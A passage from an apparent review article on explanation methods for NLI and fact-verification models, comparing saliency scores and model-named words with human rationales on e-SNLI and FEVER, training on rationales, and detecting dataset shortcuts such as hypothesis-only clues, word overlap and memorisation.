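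| Random words | 26.54 | 26.54 | 33.90 | 33.90 |

Fine-tuning brought Saliency and Input×Gradient closer to the human rationales in all 12 comparisons on these two datasets. The gains were large only for Llama-2, which started well behind the other models on e-SNLI and roughly caught up. Some of the other gains were only one to three points, which could be noise with 300 test examples. On FEVER, the best score after fine-tuning was still less than seven points above chance.

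The scores from before fine-tuning are also hard to interpret. Fayyaz and colleagues computed the gradients for the correct label, but before training the models were right on only 31% to 38% of e-SNLI pairs, about chance for three labels. Those gradients therefore mostly explain an answer the model would not have given. The classification prompt may have lowered accuracy because it ran the premise and hypothesis together without marking where one ended. Some of what the models learned from 5,000 examples may have been how to read that prompt.

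Fine-tuning did not similarly improve the match between the words the models named and those people named. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2's words matched people's fairly well (45.65), although it could hardly do the task. It could pick out the words that justify a label when the prompt supplied the label, but it evidently didn't use them to choose one. GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers did not fine-tune, had the best match in the table, scoring 52.53 on e-SNLI and 43.23 on FEVER. Given Llama-2's result, a high score of this kind is weak evidence about how a model chooses a label.

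After fine-tuning, the match between the words Llama-3 named and the human evidence fell from 43.07 to 30.03 on e-SNLI, only a few points above chance. Training on thousands of examples whose only correct response was a one-word label may have made the model worse at following a request for a list. Fayyaz and colleagues note that models sometimes return the wrong number of words, or words that aren't in the text, and either would lower the score. The drop may therefore reflect a loss of general ability rather than a worse grasp of the reasons. On FEVER, the same model's match improved slightly.

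On FEVER, the words each of the three models named as important scored below chance against the human rationales, both before and after fine-tuning. These rationales are stretches of text, so they include words such as "on" in "Alton, on, October, 15". A model asked for important words will reasonably leave out "on", while a random selection will often include it.

### Masking the words

To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues masked the chosen words and counted how often the predicted label changed. If $\hat{y}(x)$ is the label for the full input and $\hat{y}(x \setminus r)$ the label with the words $r$ masked, the flip rate over $N$ examples is

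$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i \setminus r_i) \neq \hat{y}(x_i)\right]$$

It is a coarser measure than comprehensiveness because it doesn't count drops in confidence that leave the label unchanged. Fayyaz and colleagues included the examples a model got wrong, which some earlier work had discarded.

Before fine-tuning, the test could hardly measure which words mattered to the models, because masking every word of the e-SNLI pairs changed none of the labels from Mistral or Llama-2. Fayyaz and colleagues explain that these models were heavily biased towards one label. Llama-2 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the pairs.

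Llama-3 also answered "entailment" more than 80% of the time, yet masking everything changed 79% of its labels. Presumably its default label for fully masked text was different. So a biased model can have a flip rate near zero or near 80%, depending on whether it gives its usual answer when the text is fully masked. In both cases, the flip rate is weak evidence of how the model uses the words.

After fine-tuning, the test worked much better. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed.

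| Words masked | e-SNLI: Mistral | e-SNLI: Llama-2 | e-SNLI: Llama-3 | FEVER: Mistral | FEVER: Llama-2 | FEVER: Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 16.33 | 33.00 | 22.33 | 7.33 | 8.33 | 11.33 |
| Highest saliency | 50.00 | 46.67 | 45.00 | 12.33 | 12.33 | 12.33 |
| Human rationale | 50.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 | 18.67 | 14.33 | 18.00 |
| Random | 27.00 | 26.67 | 28.33 | 5.00 | 7.00 | 8.67 |
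| All | 68.67 | 57.33 | 81.33 | 23.00 | 19.33 | 29.67 |

On e-SNLI, masking the words people marked changed the label about half the time, nearly twice as often as masking the same number of random words. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned models rely on those words, and it agrees with the removal tests on BERT and RoBERTa. Some labels can stay the same even when a model relies on the masked words, because its answer to an empty text sometimes matches its original answer. Masking the whole pair of texts changed only 57% to 81% of labels, and masking the words people marked changed 63% to 87% as many labels as that. Models also tend to keep an entailment label when matching words are masked in both texts.

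The human rationales changed the label at least as often as the model's own explanations in every column. On this test, people identified the words a model depended on at least as well as the model's gradients did, even though gradient methods are designed to find those words.

Masking the words a model named as its reasons changed the fewest labels. For Mistral and Llama-3 on e-SNLI, it changed fewer than masking random words did. Part of the gap may come from lists that were too short or included words not in the text, which left fewer words to mask. Even so, a user who asked these models for their reasons would have received a poor guide to what affected the answer.

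Fine-tuning can also lower the flip rate. Fayyaz and colleagues tested models on MedicalBios, a set of short biographies in which the model has to name the person's medical profession. The models were already 83% to 90% accurate on it. Masking the human rationales changed 44% of Mistral's labels before fine-tuning and 14% after. They suggest that the model learned additional cues from the training set and could use those when the obvious words were masked. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model better at a task while making it less dependent on the words people cite.

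### Why so few verdicts changed on FEVER

Masking everything changed only 19% to 30% of the fine-tuned models' FEVER verdicts. Some of the difference from e-SNLI arises because FEVER has two labels here and e-SNLI has three. If the labels are equally common and a model gives every masked text the same answer, masking should change about two thirds of its answers with three labels and half with two. The FEVER figures are still far below half.

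Another possible reason is that "everything" meant only the evidence, as the results from before fine-tuning suggest. Masking everything at that stage changed none of Llama-2's verdicts and 1.33% of Llama-3's. If both models gave one label regardless of the text, each model's accuracy would equal that label's share of the test set. Llama-2 was right 45% of the time, so the two labels would have shares of about 45% and 55%. A model giving a single label could then be right at most about 55% of the time, but Llama-3 was right 70% of the time.

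The other masks fit this reading too. For Llama-3, masking the human rationales, the words in the model's own rationales, or everything each changed 1.33% of verdicts, while masking random words changed 12.67%. Masking a few random words is unlikely to matter more than masking the whole input, so the first three masks may have covered only the evidence, where people marked their rationales and where the prompt directed the model, while the random words sometimes came from the claim. Fayyaz and colleagues describe the test as masking the entire input, so this explanation remains an inference from their numbers.

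If this is right, the fine-tuned models reached the same verdict without the evidence in 70% to 81% of cases. With two labels, many of those matches could be coincidence. Others could come from memory, since FEVER's claims are about popular Wikipedia pages, which these models have very likely read. A model that remembers where the Lincoln–Douglas debates took place doesn't need the evidence to judge a claim about their location. The models may also be able to infer the verdict from the claim's wording. Whatever the explanation, they relied on the evidence less than the task was meant to require, and a good overlap between the model's highlighted words and the human rationale would not reveal that.

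### Accuracy within one training run and across models

Fayyaz and colleagues measured accuracy and agreement with human rationales after each of ten fine-tuning passes. For Input×Gradient, the two rose together, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.97 on FEVER and up to 0.98 on e-SNLI. But Prasad and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's accuracy and its importance alignment, which is how much it uses the words people expect.

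The two results are compatible because accuracy varies for a different reason in each. A model that answers "entailment" to everything does not need to use the words "women" and "men". As it learns the task, it has to start using words that distinguish the labels. People mark many of the same words, so agreement rises with accuracy. Two models that have both learned the task may differ in size, pretraining or architecture, and one may be more accurate because it uses clues that no annotator marked.

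This would also explain why Prasad and colleagues' expert measure correlated with accuracy only when they included the bag-of-words model, which had barely learned the task. In Fayyaz and colleagues' results, too, the more accurate model did not always match people better. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3 was more accurate than Mistral on FEVER (70% against 62%), but its saliency scores matched people's less well (34.29 against 37.96). On MedicalBios, where accuracy could improve little, the correlation between accuracy and this match within a run was −0.09 for Llama-2 and about 0.6 for the other two models.

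The two quantities will also correlate strongly within a run if both rise quickly during the first few training passes and then level off, even if neither depends much on the other. The significance tests treat successive passes as independent observations, although each pass starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

On e-SNLI, the match between the words the models named and the human evidence correlated negatively with accuracy for all three models, reaching −0.90 for Llama-3. Choosing a label and explaining it are evidently separate skills in these models, and training on labels alone improves only the choice of label.

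### Written explanations

Later work on larger, newer models reaches a similar conclusion about the explanations models give when asked. *Mind the Gap* tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. Their explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the models' decision process. When asked for an edit that would change their answer, the models did not always produce one that worked.

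Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, tried to close the gap between a model's answers and its explanations by training. They compared the words emphasised in each explanation with the attributions for the model's answer, and built pairs of explanations in which one matched the attributions better than the other. They then used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better explanation relative to the worse one. Agreement between answers and explanations improved without any loss of accuracy, and the improvement carried over to other domains. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not achieve comparable gains.

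This may explain part of the result with Llama-3. Supervised training on labels doesn't reward a model for keeping its explanations consistent with its answers, and even training on good explanations seems to reward this only weakly. The improvement depends on the attributions being accurate. If they miss what the model used, training will teach the model to describe the wrong words more consistently.

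Researchers have also compared models' written reasoning with people's explanations on e-SNLI. Two people can make the same point in different words, so *GIER* (2025) compares the explanations by meaning. It uses GPT-4.1 to split each explanation into steps, then gives pairs of steps to a DeBERTa model fine-tuned for NLI, with the language model's step as the premise and the human step as the hypothesis. The human step counts as covered if DeBERTa scores either entailment or contradiction above 80%.

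For the running pair, a person might write "Women are not men" and a model might write "The premise mentions women but the hypothesis mentions men". The method could recognise that both concern the same contrast, which a list of highlighted words could not show. But contradiction also counts, so a model that wrote "The women could be men" might get credit for the same step. The score measures whether a model's reasoning covers the points people raise, not whether it agrees with them. The method also uses one fine-tuned NLI model to judge another model's reasoning about NLI, so any shortcuts in the judge will affect the result.

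Sun distinguishes explanations of an answer from chain-of-thought reasoning, which a model writes before it answers. Reasoning that comes first can influence the answer, but it may not help models trained on a particular task. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that such models did consistently worse when they reasoned first than when they answered directly. Of several ways of adding rationales to the training, only one, Align, consistently beat training on labels alone. The paper attributes Align's advantage to its strong focus on learning the label.

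*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) adds that training on written rationales helps considerably on some difficult tasks, but helps less on simpler ones and can even distract the model. SNLI pairs like the running example are probably fairly simple for current models, so training on rationales may do little to improve accuracy on them. Neither paper shows whether this training changes which parts of the two texts a model relies on.

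### Training on human rationales

Researchers can also train a classifier on the words people marked, usually by adding a second penalty to the ordinary one for wrong labels. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) applies this method to BERT, using all of e-SNLI's training pairs, about 550,000.

They turned each rationale into a target for attention. If $e_i$ is 1 for a word people cited and 0 otherwise, the target for word $i$ is $d_i = e_i / \sum_k e_k$. For the running pair, "women", "men", "running" and "walking" would each have a target of 0.25 and every other token a target of 0. Each trained head $h$ gets a penalty $P_h$ for missing the target, and the total loss includes the average of these penalties over the $H$ trained heads:

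$$P_h = \sum_i (d_i - a_{h,i})^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\frac{P_1 + \dots + P_H}{H}$$

Here $a_{h,i}$ is the attention weight from the classification marker to token $i$ in head $h$ of the last layer, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second penalty. If a head assigns 0.10 to each of the four words and 0.60 to the separator, its penalty is $4 \times 0.15^2 + 0.60^2 = 0.45$. If it assigns 0.25 to each word, the penalty is zero.

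The marker's attention weights are a good choice because they are the only ones in the last layer that affect the prediction. The model uses rationales only during training and classifies test pairs from the two texts alone.

e-SNLI's rules barred workers from highlighting premise words in neutral pairs, so training on the highlights alone would have taught the model, through the extra penalty, to ignore the premise in those pairs. To avoid this, when a worker had highlighted only the hypothesis, Stacey and colleagues took the target from the written explanation, which usually mentions words from both texts.

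One study compared 25 models trained with rationales to 25 trained without them. The best version used the rationales to train only three of the 12 attention heads, so the other nine could serve other functions.

| Test set | Labels only | With rationales | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77% | 90.17% | +0.40 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36% | 80.15% | +0.79 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 72.28% | 73.19% | +0.91 |
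| HANS | 56.83% | 58.42% | +1.59 |
| ANLI | 31.81% | 31.41% | −0.40 |

SNLI-hard consists of test pairs that a model gets wrong when it is given only the hypothesis. The gain on these pairs was twice the gain on SNLI as a whole, as one would expect if the rationales made the model attend more to the premise. The gains are small, however, and the drop on ANLI was not significant. With DeBERTa, a stronger encoder, accuracy on SNLI rose only from 92.59% to 92.69%.

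Stacey and colleagues tested whether the extra penalty helped simply by making it harder for the model to memorise its training data. They shuffled the targets among the words of each sentence. Models trained on the shuffled targets scored 89.50% on SNLI and 78.84% on SNLI-hard, worse than models trained with no rationales, so on this task it mattered which words people had marked.

Results on other tasks are less encouraging. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained BERT and DeBERTa on sentiment, hate speech and stance detection. They compared human rationales with an equal number of random words, drawn where possible from words that people had not marked. The random words often improved performance just as much as the rationales. Regularisation helped most with only 100 or 200 training examples. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that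 there was nothing to learn, regularisation stopped the models from memorising them. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from added noise.

The amount of data may explain why the two studies disagree about random words. Noise is useful when a model can memorise 100 examples, but with 550,000 examples memorisation is less of a risk and noise mostly hinders the model. The tasks also differ. A film review often contains many words that point to the same verdict, so attention to a random word does little harm. In the running pair, attention to "Two" and "are" diverts the model from the only contrasts between the texts.

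Kamp and colleagues trained four models of similar size on 14 versions of six datasets, again adding a penalty on last-layer attention. On average over three runs, rationales improved BERT on six of the 14 versions, Pythia on seven, ModernBERT on eight and GPT-Neo on six. But the improvement was consistent across runs in only ten of the 56 combinations of model and dataset version (five for BERT, three for Pythia, two for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo). BERT improved most at recognising arguments about topics absent from the training data, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

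They also found that, on a hate-speech dataset, combining annotators' marks by including every word that any of them had marked mostly worked better than including only the words all of them had marked. The many span pairs in SpanEx that only one annotator marked may therefore be useful for training, even though they look like disagreement.

### Attention can move without the reasons

After training on rationales, a model's attention looks much more like people's. In Stacey and colleagues' baseline, the classification marker gave 22.86% of its attention to the premise and the first separator. With all 12 heads trained, the share was 50.89%. The most-attended token was often a full stop in the baseline and more often a noun, such as "man" or "woman", after training. But the training penalised the model for attention that didn't match people's, so the closer match mainly shows that the training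 worked, and does not show that the model now chooses its label for the same reasons people do.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this by also scoring the models with attribution methods that the training had not targeted. They trained BigBird, a RoBERTa-based encoder, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Their agreement score is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen word from the human rationale ranks above a randomly chosen word outside it, so 50 is chance level.

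They trained three kinds of attribution to match human evidence: last-layer attention, Input×Gradient, and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. The table shows results for the two attention-based methods. DecompX, which they used only for checking, traces each word's contribution through the whole network. The accuracy columns give F1 on SST, the training dataset, and on Movies, a dataset of longer reviews.

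| Training | Attention | Rollout | DecompX | SST | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 94.36 | 91.01 |
| Attention matched to people | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 94.33 | 93.10 |
| Rollout matched to people | 37.0 | 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.09 | 92.72 |
| Attention, match enforced | 87.6 | 28.2 | 56.8 | 94.45 | 90.59 |
| Rollout, match enforced | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.11 | 89.56 |

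Training last-layer attention more than doubled its agreement with people, but DecompX's agreement hardly changed. When the researchers looked at each layer separately, only the top layer had become more human-like. The model could keep using other words in the lower layers, where the extra penalty did not apply, and then direct its last-layer attention to the words people had marked.

Matching rollout is harder to fake because it involves every layer. With the usual sum of two penalties, the model mostly ignored the demand, and its rollout score rose by less than a point. Ferreira and colleagues therefore enforced the match by minimising the label penalty subject to a limit $b$ on the explanation penalty:

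$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b$$

Enforcing the match with human evidence for rollout changed the model. Agreement rose on every attribution method, including DecompX, where it went from 57.5 to 81.3. But F1 fell by about three points on the training domain and by one to three on the other datasets. Enforcing the match for Input×Gradient also raised agreement on every method, but F1 fell more on the other datasets than it did with rollout. The models that relied most on the words people marked were less accurate. Across training runs, agreement with people did not predict which models would do well on new data.

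Sentiment may be an unusually hard case for this method. People tend to mark a few strongly worded phrases in a review, but the rest of the review can also help a classifier. In a short NLI pair, the marked words may contain nearly everything that matters, so a classifier that relies on them could lose less useful information. Ferreira and colleagues expect their findings to hold for other tasks, but they tested only sentiment.

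Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise found that attention moved towards the human rationales, while explanations from SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, changed little. They also tested behaviour by planting a false clue in film reviews. In a share of 500 training reviews, they ended sentences in positive reviews with exclamation marks and sentences in negative ones with question marks. They then tested the models on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the marks reversed. The table gives F1 for BERT, averaged over three runs, when the extra penalty was the mean squared difference.

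| Training reviews with the clue | Unmodified: labels only | Unmodified: random words | Unmodified: human rationales | Reversed: labels only | Reversed: random words | Reversed: human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

When 75% of the training reviews contained the clue, human rationales raised the score on unmodified reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, while random words made almost no difference. The random words never included the planted punctuation, so the advantage of human rationales cannot come merely from steering attention away from it. The model must have learned more about the words that express an opinion. But it still followed the punctuation when the two conflicted, scoring only 0.01 on the reversed reviews. For DeBERTa, the advantage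 over random words was less consistent and depended on the form of the penalty.

SHAP did not detect this improvement, so unchanged attributions do not prove that a model's reasons have stayed the same. Human-like attention does not prove a change in reasons either. For NLI, the gain on SNLI-hard and the failure of shuffled rationales are better evidence of a real change than the attention scores. They suggest a modest shift towards using the premise, but don't show whether the model now compares "women" with "men". The rise in gradient-based agreement that Fayyaz and colleagues found is also more informative than it would be after training on rationales, because their models were trained only on labels, which did not reward human-like scores.

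## What mismatches reveal about shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in a dataset without the reasoning the task is meant to require. Herrewijnen and colleagues had to plant theirs in film reviews, but NLI and fact-verification datasets contain shortcuts that nobody put there on purpose. A model that relies on a shortcut should use different evidence than people do, so comparing the two may reveal it, though how well this works depends on the shortcut. Three shortcuts are well documented: using only one of the two texts, counting shared words, and answering from memory.

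### Using only one text

In 2018, two groups trained classifiers on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises. Always choosing the most common label would be right 34.3% of the time. The classifier that Gururangan and colleagues used, which looks only at single words and pairs of adjacent words, was right 67.0% of the time, and the neural network that Poliak and colleagues trained was right 69.0% of the time. The clues come from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses:

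| Label | Typical clues | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors | replacing a specific word with a general one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, because | adding a detail or reason that the premise lacks |
| Contradiction | nobody, sleeping, cat | emptying the scene, putting active people to sleep, or replacing a dog |

SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their sample entailment, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the strongest clues. Each clue is fairly rare. "Sleeping", for example, appears in only 3.2% of contradictions, but Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of its occurrences were in contradictions.

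The researchers also tested nine other datasets. On six of the ten, a model that saw only the hypothesis was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had written hypotheses to fit assigned labels. There was no gain on SICK, where people only judged existing pairs.

FEVER has the same problem. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on the claims alone, and it was right 61.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Annotators had often made a claim false by negating it, so 83% of training claims containing "did not" were refuted, as were 88% of those containing "failed to". The claim about Simona Halep contains "failed to", so a model that relied only on that phrase would predict "refutes" whatever the evidence.

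These experiments show that a dataset allows shortcuts, but a model given both texts may not use them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore tested full models separately on the Easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and the Hard pairs (SNLI-hard), which it had not. The best of three full models was right on 93.4% of the Easy pairs and 72.7% of the Hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on the clues in the hypothesis. The gap supports this, but a model that used only those clues would have got every Hard pair wrong, so this one must often have used the premise as well.

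Those are old models, and the obvious question is whether newer ones have outgrown the problem. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed every noun from the test pairs and measured how much of each model's advantage over chance survived:

$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{without nouns}} - c}{s_{\text{intact}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. A fine-tuned RoBERTa was right on 87.8% of intact MultiNLI pairs and about 73% of altered ones, so it kept 72% of its advantage over guessing. It was the only model in the table fine-tuned for the task.

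| | MultiNLI: share kept | ANLI: share kept |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% |

ANLI's writers were trying to fool a model, so they had reason to avoid easy clues. Almost every system, whatever its size, did far worse on ANLI than on MultiNLI. The exception is Grok 4.7, the only system that reasons before answering, but it was tested on just 400 items per task.

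A model can do well on pairs with their nouns removed without taking shortcuts, because the remaining words may still contrast. The running pair, for example, would become "Two are running" and "Two are walking". Better evidence of shortcuts comes from 368 new pairs, most of them written either in MultiNLI's style or without its known clues. With nouns removed, all eight large models kept more of their performance on the pairs in MultiNLI's style. This advantage reversed when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis instead removed function words, which include clues such as "not".

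A model that ignores the premise should be fairly easy to spot on contradictions in a comparison with human evidence. An accurate explanation of its answer to the running pair would give "women" and "running" no importance and would not link "women" to "men".

### Counting shared words

A model can use both texts and still not compare their meanings. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed HANS to check for three rules of thumb that would lead a model to answer "entailment" too readily:

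| Rule: the premise entails... | Premise | Hypothesis the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| anything made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it fails, and filled each template 1,000 times. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any order, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just for being odd.

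Few training examples contradict these rules, so training does little to steer a model away from them. In MultiNLI, 2,158 training pairs support the word-overlap rule and 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with another shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever that pattern appears.

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, trained three older models on the same data, and tested all four on HANS. The models were nearly always right when the correct answer was entailment. When it wasn't, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing between the two answers would give 50%. BERT always answered entailment when the subject and object had changed places. People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, and crowd workers averaged 76%. But they did about equally well on both answers (75%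 and 77%), so they were probably not using the shortcuts.

Adding 30,000 similar examples to the training data largely fixed the problem. But when none of the passive sentences in the added examples entailed their hypotheses, BERT misclassified every passive sentence that did. It had apparently replaced the rule "shared words mean entailment" with "a passive means no entailment".

Models fine-tuned in the ordinary way still tend to predict entailment when two sentences share words. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base was right on 84.6% of MultiNLI pairs but only 9.5% of HANS pairs where the words overlap without entailment, though the HANS figure varied a lot between runs. Training designed to discourage shortcuts raised it to 54.3%. Larger models do better but still have the problem. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that versions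 of LLaMA and Qwen fine-tuned on a small part of MultiNLI were right on 39.2% and 45.1% of all non-entailed HANS pairs, which is below chance. Both might do better with more training data.

Filtering a test set for one shortcut can leave another in place. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) labelled SNLI hypotheses using only the number of word sequences they shared with the premise. This method did better on the Hard pairs than on the Easy ones, so a good score on the Hard pairs doesn't rule out reliance on overlap.

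### Answering from memory

A model that classifies a FEVER claim using information learned in pretraining will be wrong whenever the evidence differs from that information. It is hard to tell whether a model is relying on this information or on the claim's wording, because either lets it classify the claim without using the evidence.

Schuster and colleagues tried to separate the effect of wording from that of world knowledge with a simpler claim-only classifier. It was right 57.3% of the time when it started from pretrained word vectors, which hold some knowledge of the world, and 54.1% when it started from random ones. They infer that wording matters more. That seems right for their classifier, but pretrained word vectors hold much less world knowledge than a network trained on whole articles.

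The models Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned seem to have kept most of their FEVER verdicts without the evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) makes this less surprising. It reports that a RoBERTa model trained on claims alone was right 79.1% of the time when the only labels were "supports" and "refutes", and that adding the evidence raised this to 92.2%. With all three labels, the figures were 61.5% and 88.9%, presumably because a claim's wording can't show whether the evidence is sufficient.

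A model might also have memorized the benchmark. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could check this for OLMo, whose pretraining data are public. In those data, they found text from the premises of 72% of the pairs in ANLI's first round, but only 21% of the pairs in MultiNLI. Long hypotheses from either benchmark hardly ever appeared. If memorization helped the models cope with damaged pairs, the damage should have had less effect on pairs with familiar premises. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a significant difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance. Familiarity with the premises evidently didn't explain the models' robustness.

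A model that answers from memory should rely heavily on the names in the claim and very little on the evidence. Checking this requires an explanation method that can distinguish use of memory from use of the evidence. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested whether common methods can do this. They asked models short factual questions and supplied a passage with a false answer. For example, one passage placed the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. The answer "Ankara" must come from the passage and "Newport" from memory, so the researchers knew which source a correct explanation should identify before they tested each method.

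They then measured how well the five highest importance scores in the passage predicted which source the model had used. Integrated gradients and attention removed only about 9% of the uncertainty about the source. The attention scores came from a single head in the last layer, chosen much as Ray Choudhury and colleagues chose theirs. Deleting one word at a time and recording the effect typically removed about 20%, but results varied widely between models and datasets. When there were two passages, deletion and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one and attention the earlier one, regardless of content.

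Most worryingly, integrated gradients and attention had scored well on removal tests of faithfulness. Passing those tests evidently doesn't show that a method can be used to answer this more specific question.

MechLight, the researchers' own method, was the most consistent overall. It finds the attention head that most favours the model's answer over the rival one, then highlights the words that head attends to. But it requires both candidate answers, and its rule for picking the head depends on which source the model used, so some of its success may come from information that a user wouldn't have. It would also be hard to apply to fact verification, where the answer is a label such as "refutes" and not a word in the evidence.

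The study covers models of up to 7 billion parameters and questions whose answer comes from a single source. An NLI label depends on two texts together, so it is probably harder to explain. Still, if integrated gradients can hardly show whether a model used a passage about Ankara, a low score for FEVER evidence is a weak reason to conclude that a model ignored it.

### A mismatch without a shortcut

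Explanation methods are only one source of false alarms. Annotators also leave out valid reasons, so an annotator and a model could pick different contrasts in the running pair, with no overlap, and both be right. On SNLI entailments, removal tests can make even human-like reasoning look bad.

Some reasoning from only one text is sensible, too. One dataset that Poliak and colleagues tested asks whether a participant in an event had properties such as sentience. Their hypothesis-only model was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the best published model that saw both texts. It had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns aren't. A comparison with human evidence would correctly show that this model ignores the premise, but the model would be using a fact about the world, not a quirk of the dataset. Poliak and colleagues don't consider this strictly wrong, though it makes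 the dataset a less interesting test of inference.

### A shortcut without a mismatch

The opposite error, missing a shortcut because the model's evidence matches people's, is probably more dangerous because people have less reason to investigate such a model. Many words that serve as shortcuts are also valid evidence. Suppose the premise is "A man is playing a guitar" and the hypothesis is "A man is sleeping". People would highlight "playing" and "sleeping". A model that has learned only that "sleeping" signals a contradiction would match half of their evidence. Similarly, "not" may be both a clue to the label and the word that makes a sentence a contradiction.

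On neutral pairs, a model that ignores the premise can match human highlights perfectly. e-SNLI's workers could highlight only words in the hypothesis for these pairs, so if the hypothesis adds that the man is tall, "tall" is the obvious choice. The word is also one of the strongest clues in the dataset, since 93% of its occurrences are in neutral hypotheses. A model that checked the premise for the man's height might get a lower agreement score for doing so.

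A model that relies on word overlap can appear to agree or disagree with humans depending on how the human evidence was recorded. SpanEx's software adds a synonym link for nearly every word that appears in both texts, so a model that only looks for repeated words would agree very well with the completed annotations. e-SNLI's workers were told to concentrate on words that the two sentences don't share, so the same model would agree poorly with their annotations.

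Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* that all the words in a HANS hypothesis also appear in its premise. Even a perfect explanation of a model that relies on overlap might therefore highlight every word, and a reader could not tell which pattern the model had used.

Their solution is to find the training examples that most influenced a prediction, then highlight the words that made those examples influential. Most training pairs contain both shared and unshared words, so it is informative if the highlights fall on the shared ones. For HANS pairs that a BERT model wrongly labelled as entailments, the top word in the training pairs was a shared one up to 80.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random choice.

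Part of this may have a simpler cause. The best version picks training pairs that resemble the test pair, and pairs that resemble a HANS example may just have many words in common. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report a suitable baseline only for their other way of picking training pairs. With that one, treating all words as equally important gave 32.0%, and highlighting raised this only to 39.5%. The method also needs test examples on which the shortcut fails, so someone has to suspect overlap before it can help.

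### Watching the evidence during fine-tuning

Most comparisons look at a model only after training. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, compares a model's attributions from one pass through the training data to the next, hoping to see when it settles on its evidence. If $E_t(x)$ holds the importance scores for the words of text $x$ after pass $t$, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation between two sets of scores, the average change over a fixed set of texts $P$ is

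$$D_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\bigl[1-\rho\bigl(E_t(x),E_{t-1}(x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Dhayalkar calls this explanation drift. The reasoning stabilization point is the first pass at which the average of $D_t$ and $D_{t+1}$ is no higher than the median drift for the whole run.

He fine-tuned two small encoders, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five passes on a sentiment task and on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The stabilization point was the third pass in every run, but this follows from the definition. Five passes give four drift values, say 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with a median of 0.25. The first two average 0.45, which is above the median, and the middle two average exactly 0.25. The same happens with any four values that fall steadily, so the result shows only that drift declined.

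The drift curve may still be useful, but a model can settle on poor evidence. One that learned early to rely on "walking" and never changed would look very stable. In his other experiment, Dhayalkar gave 80% of the training examples an artificial marker that revealed the label, and left the validation examples clean. The marker's share of the total importance peaked around the third pass, while validation accuracy stayed fairly high. DistilBERT's best accuracy on QNLI was 84.6%, compared with 88.9% without the markers, and someone without a clean run for comparison might easily miss that loss. Seeing the marker's share rise, however, requires knowing which word to watch.

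### Control tests

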